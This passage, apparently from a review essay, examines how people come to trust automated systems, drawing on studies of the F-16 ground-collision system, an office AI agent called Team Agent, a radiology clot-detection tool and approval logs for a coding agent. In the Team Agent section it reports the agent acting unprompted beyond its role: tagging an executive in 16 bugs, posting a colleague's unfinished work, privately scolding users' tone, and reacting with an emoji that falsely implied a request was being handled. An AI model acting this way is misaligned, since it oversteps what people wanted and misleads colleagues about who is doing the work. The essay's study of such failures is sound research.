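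Pilots can learn from a rescue that the system can work, but not how often it fails. Uneventful flights produce no stories, and a dramatic video may influence a pilot more than a long record of tests. Engineers had also tested Auto-GCAS extensively, which gave the pilots another reason for confidence. Workers who knew their AI only through success stories would have much less reason to trust it.

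Pilots could experience an automatic recovery in training without being in danger, because the F-16 also has a system that starts one when the pilot presses a button. Jedick, in *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, describes a flight that rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet and entered a steep dive before the pilot pressed the button and the computer took over. By the second year, instructors were telling pilots to use this system in training. It familiarised them with the recovery, which already resembled the wings-level pull-up they would fly themselves. However, using the button does not show pilots whether Auto-GCAS will detect a danger they have missed.

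The system also made early errors that left pilots uncertain. Lyons reports that the key to dealing with this uncertainty was attributing each error to a cause and providing technical information. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), which covers the first year's interviews, found that pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware problems. If a sensor has failed on one aircraft, pilots can reasonably keep trusting the design on others. But a pilot in the air depends on the sensor as much as on the design, and a habit of blaming components could delay the discovery of a flaw that every aircraft shares.

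In the second year, pilots worried about a new kind of needless activation, but their trust in the system kept rising. By the third year they understood the problem, could predict and partly control it, and knew a fix was coming. A known fault that people can work around may therefore harm trust less than a rarer one that nobody can explain.

Pilots did not always decide for themselves whether to fly with the system on. In the first year some units flew with it off, and others switched it off for formation flights, so a record of use would partly measure each unit's policy. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used survey data from 142 operational pilots and found that those who considered the system more useful also reported using it more. The study cannot establish the direction of this link, because using the system may also have convinced pilots of its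 value.

The rise in trust is hard to attribute to one cause. Between the first year and the third, pilots saw more rescues, gained more experience and received more training, and there was no comparison group without these changes. The researchers also passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so pilots in the third year were judging a better version. Lyons gives results for each year's group, not for individuals over time. Survey responses fell by 46%, and if pilots who disliked the system were less likely to reply, average trust would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

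### When trust changes how pilots fly

Very high trust can be a problem if it leads pilots to take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower because of it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool.

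The disagreement centred on the chevrons, two arrowheads on the pilot's display that move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the system takes over. Test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate a recovery, or pull up before it began. But pilots could also use them to judge how much closer to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

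By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, or firing at ground targets from a low-flying aircraft. This could be a sensible use of a reliable cue or the start of over-reliance. Interviews and surveys can't determine which, because that depends on whether pilots fly lower than before. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew.

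The designers of Auto-GCAS aimed to prevent up to 98% of crashes of the kinds that had happened in the past. If pilots would otherwise have 100 such crashes, preventing 98% would leave two, and pilots would have to get into 50 times as much danger before the number returned to 100. But the 98% figure comes from accidents before pilots had the system. If it prevented only 80% of crashes among pilots who deliberately flew close to the ground, five times as much danger would be enough to bring the number back to 100.

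### From one narrow task to AI teammates

Some of these lessons should apply to an AI that shares work in a hospital or an office. Staff there also dislike needless interruptions, hear about a system from colleagues before they use it, and want to know why it failed. They could practise with the AI on cases where mistakes do no harm, as the pilots did with their button.

The nuisance criterion is harder to copy in a hospital. Waiting until the last moment does a pilot almost no harm if the recovery succeeds, but a patient with sepsis may get worse while an alert system waits for clearer signs. People on a ward also have partly conflicting goals, so there is no equivalent point at which everyone agrees on what to do.

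Auto-GCAS has one task and behaves the same way each time, so pilots can learn a good deal from a rescue in one aircraft about what to expect in another. AI agents can do one office task well and a similar one badly, and an update can change what they do, so even a colleague's true story about an agent may be a poor guide to its next task. A successful rescue by Auto-GCAS is also easier to recognise than a success on a hospital ward, because a video shows the ground approaching and the aircraft pulling away.

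Aircraft that fly themselves for longer come closer to being teammates. Wang (2025) and six co-authors reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests, from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. They argue that trust varies as the factors behind it change, that this variation affects how people behave, and that models which treat trust as a fixed result of those factors don't capture it. The analysis covers normal autonomous flight, so it offers little evidence about how trust recovers after a serious failure.

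The US Navy faces a similar trust problem with uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside its fighters. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen By Actually Flying With Them* quotes a speaker who contrasts these aircraft with human wingmen, whom pilots can question about their actions after a flight. Auto-GCAS pilots could do without such a conversation because the system intervened only to prevent a collision with the ground.

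## An AI agent placed in office teams: a study by interview

The AI agents that companies began adding to office teams in 2026 have many tasks, unlike Auto-GCAS, and work in the same chats and documents as everyone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), for example, describes an agent that joins a company's Slack channels, remembers what people write there and takes on tasks from anyone in the channel. Todorova's *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (2026) explains that the agent can also decide when to join a conversation.

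Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied how employees reacted to a similar agent, called Team Agent. It worked with more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The paper does not name the company, but all of its authors work at Google. Over five months, people and the agent produced more than 41,000 turns of conversation, more than 11,000 of them by the agent.

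### What Team Agent could see and do

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, code and shared documents as they would for a new colleague. People could tag it with a request, such as summarising a chat they had missed. Without being asked, it could also report software faults based on what people wrote in the chat, schedule meetings, create documents, or suggest that a long argument continue elsewhere. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable, and it could react to messages with emojis.

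Several rules limited the agent's access to information and people:

- Every team member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined.
- A team administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists it could open by default, and members could adjust its access to their own files.
- Each team's agent had a separate memory.
- The agent could not draw on private conversations when it wrote in the group chat.
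- Teams could set up a list of members who had agreed to private messages, and the agent could then start private conversations only with them.
- Adding #NoAgent to a message, document or bug prevented the agent from reading it, and a team could remove the agent from a chat at any time.

### The interviews

In June and July 2026, three researchers who had not helped to build the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the rest were programme managers, research scientists and a product manager. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each was. Four participants had used the agent for five months, and another four for only a week.

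The agent's developers co-authored the paper, so it is not an independent assessment, although they saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. They also kept changing the agent during the five months, so participants may have been judging different versions. Employees at this company were used to trying out new AI, and people elsewhere might have been less patient or more easily impressed. The agent's tasks were mostly administrative, not safety-critical, and a mistake usually wasted time or embarrassed someone.

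### Mistakes and their effect on trust

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It cited old or speculative notes with great confidence, and when two versions of a document differed, it reported a contradiction where a colleague would have seen a revision. One team's developers arrived at work to notifications about a series of such comments, and many spent part of the morning dealing with them. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. Participants complained that it "polluted" their files, which suggests that they lost some confidence in the shared documents as well as in the agent. Newcomers would have been at greater risk because they could not have recognised outdated notes.

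In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on their research at Microsoft, which covered a scientific team, a machine-learning team and their own work with agents. A plan can stay in a shared file after the team has stopped following it, and people learn of the change by talking to each other. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a common understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it. Giving an agent more files does not help it notice the drift. They cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files written to give agents context raised costs without generally improving the agents' success. The cycle is based on a small number of cases, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts when a team will run into trouble.

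In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bugs, as if the executive would help to fix software. A tag normally means that a colleague has thought about who needs to see something. After 16 pointless tags, the vice-president could start to ignore them, as hospital staff can start to ignore alarms after many false ones. The vice-president might also think less of the team that let its agent send them, although Qadri and colleagues do not report the vice-president's reaction.

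The agent could also do harm with accurate information. One participant had saved an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that they were eager to show it. The agent then posted the link. The link was correct and the agent had permission to open the file, but a colleague would have understood that the poster wasn't ready. After such an incident, people have to ask whether the agent is right and also whether they can leave unfinished work in a shared folder.

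Access rules cannot easily supply this kind of discretion. The barrier between private and group conversations prevented some leaks, but it also made the agent less useful. One participant pointed out that a good programme manager acts on what people say in private without repeating it. Another said that even engineers sometimes could not tell what to share widely. Some teams used one agent with a single memory in several chats, and a participant worried that something it learned in a group of 20 would reach a channel of 1,500.

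The same problem arises in commercial products. Anthropic lets customers set Claude Tag's access for the whole organisation, a Slack workspace or a private channel, and each level inherits the permissions and memory of the one above. These levels can help protect a private channel, but they would not have protected the poster, because it was in a folder the whole team could open.

Some participants were more upset by the agent's attempts to improve how people spoke to each other. The agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and sent a private message objecting to its language and mood. One participant then felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. Another participant admired a similar message, which the agent sent privately to an engineering lead who had told it in a team channel to stop talking. The message asked the lead to give such criticism in private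 next time. The participant who admired it concluded that the agent had feelings, but a simpler explanation is that its developers had instructed it to behave like a friendly teammate.

Participants also disagreed about whether an agent should comment on people's behaviour at all. Some said only a manager should do this. One participant, who was a manager, could imagine the agent usefully pointing out the manager's own bad behaviour when nobody else dared to.

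*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in tests of an agent that passes feedback between colleagues after video meetings. In a laboratory study of 28 people, in groups whose members already knew each other, the agent made speaking times more balanced, and 20 participants gave feedback. At a small consulting firm, only four of ten people gave feedback, and only one of them offered substantive criticism. Staff there were rushing between meetings and found the agent's questions unsuited to short internal meetings. Junior employees saw the benefit of criticising a superior without a confrontation, but senior employees thought people should learn to have that confrontation and wanted to know whose opinion they were hearing. Participants in the laboratory study had time to reflect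 and no such hierarchy.

When someone asked for help in the chat, Team Agent sometimes reacted to the message with an emoji. Colleagues took the reaction as a sign that somebody was handling the request, but nobody was. The participant who described this called it a "bystander effect". The colleagues were relying on the agent without having decided to, and they had no output to check. This was the failure most likely to damage trust between people, because the person asking for help might have concluded that the team did not care. Even one such case would be dangerous on a hospital ward, though one participant's account cannot show how often this happened.

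### Where the agent helped

The manager who described the morning lost to comments also called Team Agent a "lifesaver". Participants used it for administrative work that colleagues rarely notice, such as tracking changes in a project and passing information between teams. One participant had sent a design document to a technical lead, who missed it among other messages. A month later, the lead asked the agent for a design document. The agent found the one the lead had missed, and the lead approved it. The agent also found a software fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

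The agent could manage a busy chat well. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. It suggested a meeting when another exchange had gone on too long, and it told one participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan, which the participant appreciated.

In most of these cases the agent could succeed by searching a lot of material or noticing how much people were writing, and someone could quickly judge the result. It did much worse when it had to guess what people intended. It also suggested a meeting to colleagues who were having a lively and useful debate, and someone had to turn it down because neither side wanted it. Requiring the agent to wait for instructions would have prevented that suggestion and the 16 tags, but probably also the discovery of the software fault.

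Better timing may preserve some of the benefit. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they used an assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that arrived at a natural break, such as after committing (saving) a finished piece of work, and dismissed 62% of those that arrived mid-task. Software can easily detect a commit, but a debate in a chat has no comparable signal that people are ready for an interruption.

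### Autonomy earned in steps

Team Agent could act unprompted from its first day. Several participants thought it should have earned this freedom, as a new employee does. One said that a junior colleague gets easy tasks first, and more power only after doing them well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". After early mistakes, one participant learned not to trust the agent and began ignoring it, which left it little chance to improve its reputation with that person. Another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

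Some teams introduced their own steps. One treated the agent like a new hire and gave it minor tasks in the team's chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a similar preference among 203 surveyed users of coding agents. More than half wanted an agent's autonomy to be bounded, observable and reversible before they would extend it. Auto-GCAS, which acted in only one situation, needed no such steps with each new pilot.

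Team Agent's uneven ability made it hard to know when to trust it with more freedom. One participant said that it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rarely found in one person. A manager who sees a new engineer debug difficult code can reasonably expect that engineer not to tag a vice-president in 16 bugs, but could not infer the same about the agent from its skill at debugging.

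Suppose a team has watched an agent file 40 bug reports, 38 of them correctly, and judge ten times whether a conversation needed a meeting, four of them correctly. The agent was right 42 times out of 50, or 84%. If the team lets the agent do both jobs unprompted because of this figure, it can expect six of every ten meetings the agent schedules to be unwanted. By Lee and See's idea of specificity, trust should be high for bug reports and low for meetings, so the team would have to extend the agent's freedom one kind of task at a time.

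Judging an agent's reliability takes many tasks. An agent that fails at one task in ten has a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of completing 20 of them without a mistake. Twenty successes in a row are therefore only moderate evidence of reliability, and only for that kind of task. An update to the agent could mean that its reliability has to be judged again from the start.

Participants also could not see what the agent had learned. One told it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant had "no idea where that updated in her memory". If the agent later responded too often again, it might have forgotten the instruction, misunderstood it, or followed a different one from someone else. The same participant compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. F-16 pilots kept their trust in Auto-GCAS after errors partly because engineers could tell them the cause. Team Agent's users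 had no such explanation, so they could not tell whether a mistake should lower their trust in it on every task, on one task, or on none.

How the agent was introduced affected people's patience with it. One participant, whose team had long been experimenting with AI, compared it to a puppy that they did not yet trust but found full of potential. Another felt that it had been "thrust upon us" and disliked nearly everything it did unprompted. Qadri and colleagues conclude that people who lack control over an agent's introduction tolerate fewer of its errors. But people who come to dislike an agent may also remember its introduction as more of an imposition than it was. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people, before the agent starts work, how much say they had in its introduction.

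Formal consent did not guarantee that people felt they had a choice. One participant did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from the agent, even though the system let teams restrict these messages to a list of people who had agreed. The administrator may have set up the list badly or failed to explain it.

Qadri and colleagues recommend that developers gradually allow an agent to do more unprompted as it demonstrates competence. The interviews are good evidence that some employees want this, but they can't show that it works, because no team had a planned, staged introduction to compare with the other teams' experience. A staged introduction could also create false confidence if the early tasks are easy and differ greatly from the later ones.

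### Conversations that moved elsewhere

Several participants felt the agent was watching them, and one compared it to "big brother". Qadri and colleagues point out that the company's email and chat systems already gathered and stored data in much the same way. Unlike the agent, though, those systems did not join conversations or comment on anyone's tone. Some participants moved sensitive subjects, such as hiring, to private chats without the agent. One who had tried to build a chat where people could speak candidly thought the agent's presence undermined that effort, and another suspected their team was using its chat less.

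Nobody checked these impressions against the chat records, although comparing the number of messages before and after the agent arrived would have been a useful start. If people do withdraw, the agent loses the context it needs to avoid further mistakes, and colleagues outside the private chats lose information too. Records of the agent's work would also become misleading, since a shared channel could look calm because the people who distrusted the agent had taken their disagreements elsewhere.

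*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside work, where a researcher added a personal AI agent to group chats with friends. One group became shy when the agent joined, another asked each member for consent, and a third existed only to test the agent's limits. These friends had no employer to worry about, so that worry may not fully explain why people become guarded.

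People may also talk less because an AI has taken over tasks that used to require conversation. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about systems they used every day, such as software that assigns shifts. One worker missed the contact with managers and colleagues that arranging the work had involved. Those conversations had also let people negotiate exceptions and learn from each other. At this worker's company, someone came to check that staff followed the system. A recruiting director elsewhere said that people had to explain to the team why they rejected the AI's recommendation, but needed to give little explanation if they followed it.

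Lee and colleagues studied more established systems than Team Agent, most of them not conversational. But like Qadri and colleagues, they found in interviews that an AI can change how colleagues deal with one another even when its output is correct. An AI that reduces conversation between colleagues could make it harder for them to have good reasons to trust each other.

### Tool, teammate or organisational actor

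One participant refused to call Team Agent a teammate because "my teammates are humans", while another team gave it a name and referred to it as "she". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces this disagreement to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted machines that extend human abilities under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now defends Engelbart's side and prefers the word "supertool".

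The argument for treating a language model as a tool is that it makes clear who is responsible. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. When participants saw a model as a tool, a person made the decision and could defend it. When they saw it as a teammate, they were less sure who was responsible for the outcome, and some delayed or abandoned systems that worked well technically. Participants were happier to treat a model as a teammate while brainstorming, because a person would still choose among the ideas.

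Qadri and colleagues object that the word "tool" doesn't fit an agent that starts work by itself. A person decides when and how to use an ordinary tool and answers for the result, but nobody had asked Team Agent to tag the vice-president. Calling the agent a tool could also lead a company to assume that its procedures need not change. One could still defend the word, because a company can make an agent more like a tool. The developers interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues did this by narrowing a model's task or adding reviews. A company that did the same with Team Agent would lose some of what the agent achieved unprompted.

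The word "teammate" suits an agent that shares a team's chats and documents and takes initiative, but it may make people check its work less carefully. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, in which those who read that an AI was an employee found 18% fewer errors than the other managers. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors to individual people and 8 points more to the AI. According to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describing AI as an employee did not increase its adoption. Yet 31% of the managers surveyed already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said that their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart.

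The experiment tested how a label affects people assessing a piece of work, not how people respond to working beside an agent for months. Some of Team Agent's users lowered its status as they got to know it, calling it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". Experience might therefore weaken the label's effect, though an agent that made fewer visible mistakes might strengthen it.

Workers also want different things from an AI colleague. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* reports that Microsoft employees disagreed over whether AI should show warmth, take initiative or own the outcomes of its work. Team Agent's users were also divided over warmth and initiative. Some trusted it more because it was sociable, while others found its praise insincere. Some wanted it to challenge them, while others objected to taking direction from software. A company will not resolve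 these disagreements by choosing one label for the AI.

Qadri and colleagues propose a third description, of the agent as a non-human organisational actor. Such an agent can start work and influence what people do, but it has no experience, no personal stake in relationships and no intuitive grasp of social rules. A company therefore can't rely on embarrassment or loyalty to make it behave well, as it might with an employee. The researchers recommend permissions designed for agents, visible marks on everything an agent does, and a simple way to undo its changes. They also want teams to agree on a code of conduct for agents that reserves some decisions and conversations for people.

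These measures would address several of the failures. A visible mark could show that the emoji came from the agent and that no colleague was handling the request. With an undo button, someone who noticed the unwanted comments in time could have removed them from the document before the developers arrived. But a company could introduce both measures without calling the agent an actor. If describing AI as an employee leads managers to blame it for errors, describing it as an actor might do the same. Qadri and colleagues want organisations to specify who is responsible for an agent's actions, but they don't say who that should be when nine people have given it instructions.

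## What records of use show about reliance

Some of the employees interviewed about Team Agent thought that colleagues had moved conversations to private chats, but nobody counted the messages. Many AI systems keep logs of how people use them. These logs can cover every recommendation and response for years, including responses from people who would never agree to an interview. But they rarely contain the right answer for each case or the person's reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's output.

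### A clot-detection tool at eight hospital sites

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 chest scans from 2012 to 2024, read by 389 radiologists in a large academic health system. Doctors ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. The health system introduced an AI tool at its eight sites at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

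The tool classifies each scan as clot or no clot. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the most important image and a map of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. The radiologist makes the diagnosis in both cases.

The researchers could compare the AI's result with the radiologist's for 53,880 scans. They used software to find the diagnosis in each written report, so a few apparent disagreements may be software errors. The table shows the results per 10,000 scans.

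| | AI flagged a clot | AI found no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot | 892 | 157 | 1,049 |
| Radiologist found no clot | 174 | 8,777 | 8,951 |
| Total | 1,066 | 8,934 | 10,000 |

On average, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than flags. The gap is weak evidence about trust, because most of these patients have no clot, and any two competent readers would agree on most negative results even if neither saw the other's opinion. Someone who diagnosed a clot in 10% of patients at random would agree with 90% of the AI's negative results and only 10% of its flags.

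Agreement with the AI also does not show that it influenced the diagnosis. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards, so either it changed few diagnoses or the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before 99.7% of the alerts arrived. The log recorded when radiologists opened a scan, but not when they reached a diagnosis.

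Randomisation can separate an AI's influence from coincidental agreement. In the trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Because the option was assigned at random, such frequent agreement could not simply mean that the agent and the analysts had both recognised the better one. Hospital logs cannot rule out that explanation. They also cannot show how much weight a radiologist gave the AI's predictions, which could be measured in the experiment that found radiologists underweighting them.

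### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags. This fell to 12% by the second year and then stayed roughly level. The radiologists diagnosed a clot in only 2–3% of the scans that the AI had not flagged, and this share hardly changed.

The fall could reflect learning, if radiologists found that many of the flags they doubted were right and adjusted their trust. It could also reflect automation bias, if they began checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention another possibility, that hospitals encouraged agreement with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. In that case, radiologists could have rejected fewer flags without trusting the AI more.

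Which explanation is more worrying depends on how many of the flags were wrong. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a clot and the AI detects 88% of these clots, or 132. If it correctly leaves 86% of the other 850 patients unflagged (a specificity of 86%), it wrongly flags 119 of them. At 97% specificity, it wrongly flags about 26.

| | 86% specificity | 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 251 | About 158 |
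| Share of flags that are right | 53% | 84% |
| Share a perfect reader would reject | 47% | 16% |
| Minimum errors per 100 flags when radiologists reject 30% | 17 wrong flags accepted | 14 right flags rejected |
| Minimum errors per 100 flags when radiologists reject 12% | 35 wrong flags accepted | 4 wrong flags accepted |

With the less specific tool, the fall from 30% to 12% would mean radiologists accepted more false flags, which fits automation bias. With the more specific tool, they would have started by rejecting too many flags and ended close to the right number, which fits learning, though they might still be rejecting the wrong ones. The last two rows assume radiologists choose as well as possible, so the true number of errors could be much higher.

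The figures of 88% and 86% come from a meta-analysis of similar systems, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite. Their paper does not report the accuracy of the tool they studied, but its data make 86% specificity unlikely. If about 10% of patients had a clot, as the radiologists' diagnoses suggest, an AI with 86% specificity would wrongly flag 12.6% of all patients. The tool they studied flagged only 10.7% of patients in total, correctly or incorrectly.

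If the tool detected 88% of clots, a flag rate of 10.7% would imply that about 83% of its flags were right. A perfect reader would reject the other 17% or so, so a rejection rate of 12% would be too low. If the tool detected 94% of clots, a perfect reader would reject about 12%. Whether radiologists ended up accepting too many flags therefore depends on a difference of six percentage points in the tool's detection rate, which is unreported. The estimate is also partly circular, because it counts clots using the radiologists' own diagnoses. If they began to accept false flags, those would be counted as clots.

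The hospitals and radiologists in the data changed over time too. The researchers count the years from 2019, when the first three sites got the AI, but the other five got it between July 2020 and July 2022. The developer also improved how the alerts appeared on screen. To establish that individual radiologists changed their minds, researchers would have to follow the same people at the same sites.

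### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% in the first year to zero. At the 95th percentile, where only 5% of radiologists rejected a larger share, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgement.

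Chance could explain much of this spread. Of the 169 radiologists whose diagnoses could be compared with the AI's, 85 had read only 1,920 scans between them, so they had about two flags each over the whole period. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any flag, 71% of those with two flags would reject neither and 29% would reject at least half. A hospital that called the first group trusting and the second sceptical would be wrong, because the groups would differ only by chance. The 42 busiest radiologists had about 100 flags each, so differences among them would be much more informative.

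The gender difference also calls for caution. Female radiologists rejected an average of 12% of flags and male radiologists 18%, a gap that would be unusual by chance alone. But the averages counted a radiologist with a handful of flags as much as one with hundreds, and the researchers examined several characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. Years of experience had no clear effect.

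The log also recorded whether radiologists moved the pointer over the AI's image before signing a report, which suggested that they had looked at the AI's evidence. The researchers divided radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Share of flags the group hovered over | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who rarely looked and those who often looked rejected flags equally often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose that those who rarely looked bypassed the AI, while those who often looked examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. Urbanside's breast and lung radiologists differed in much the same way. If this explanation is right, hover data could help managers distinguish the two kinds of rejection.

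But a radiologist can ignore the alert and still study the scan carefully. The link could also run the other way, if radiologists hover more over flags that already look wrong to them. The log is of little help here, because it recorded every hover as lasting exactly one minute. The researchers also did not know which flags were right, so they could not tell whether the group with the highest agreement was the most accurate.

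### What second scans can reveal

A later scan might show which side was right in a disagreement. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days.

When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found none on 54% of the second scans. On another 31%, the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect. When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both found one on 31%. Judging from these percentages, the two groups had only about 48 and 26 patients, so the 31% in the second group represents about eight people.

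A second scan can't reliably show whether the patient had a clot at the first, so the 54% should not be read as the share of radiologists' overrides that were wrong. Doctors treat patients who have clots, and a clot may be gone by the next scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on only 36% of second scans. A clot found after the radiologist rejected the AI's flag could be one the radiologist missed or one that formed later.

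The patients who returned were also unusual. In every group, fewer than 10% of patients had a second scan within 30 days. Doctors are more likely to order one if they doubt the first result or if the patient gets worse. Patients with a missed clot may therefore be more likely to return than patients whose flags were false, which would make radiologists' rejections look worse than they were. But some patients with a missed clot may have died or gone to another hospital, which would have the opposite effect.

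Death rates do not yet show how the AI affected patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, which is true of the share of patients who died within a year (11.7% before and 11.8% after). But the share who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is too large an increase to put down to chance. The AI may not have caused this increase, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, and the later years included the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI to estimate its effect on patients.

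### Approving a coding agent's actions

Radiologists respond to one result at a time, while software developers can decide in advance how much an AI agent may do without approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or let the agent proceed by itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how users' use of automatic approval changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

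Trust would appear to grow with experience if measured only by approvals, but might appear to shrink if measured only by interruptions. Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The same objection can therefore be logged as a refused request from a new user or an interruption from an experienced one, so comparing interruptions alone would exaggerate the difference in how often the two groups object.

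Anthropic described the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It also acknowledged that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some users may have wanted more automation from the start and only changed the settings later. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it well before their 750th session. In that case, experienced users would be more trusting than new ones even if nobody's trust had grown.

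Newer figures show that reliance depends on what the agent submits for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans. A plan usually describes work that has not begun, and users can compare it with what they want, whereas a permission request may concern one technical command among dozens. Rejecting a plan does not necessarily imply distrust, because reading it may change users' minds about what they want.

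Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve commands without reading them. That may be true, but the rate alone does not establish it, because most commands are probably safe. If 3% of commands were harmful and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97% without making a mistake.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out the users who rely on the agent most, because they have turned off its permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If more of the trusting users turn off requests, the approval rate among the remaining requests could fall while overall reliance rises.

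In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans so that software, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. New users' settings are now weaker evidence of their trust, because they get this one unless they choose another. Anthropic published the approval figures to support the change, so it had an interest in portraying manual approval as a habit.

### Success rates differ by task

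Whether users approve too much depends partly on how often the agent succeeds at the tasks they give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for the agents its own researchers use. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

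The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), 35% of those that involved launching the runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code to operate finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates for broader categories between August and October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

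As with Team Agent, people therefore have to decide how much to trust the AI for each kind of task. Trust based on the average across tasks would be too low for monitoring a training run and too high for writing serving code.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. If a team gives an agent 50 monitoring tasks and 50 tasks writing serving code, with the success rates above, the agent succeeds 52% of the time. If the team later gives it 80 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks, it succeeds about 68% of the time without having improved at either. Such a rise would reflect better calibration by the researchers, who would have learned which tasks to delegate.

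Low trust can also be compatible with heavy use. Imagine a task that takes a researcher three hours. Checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour and always reveals a failure, after which the researcher does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

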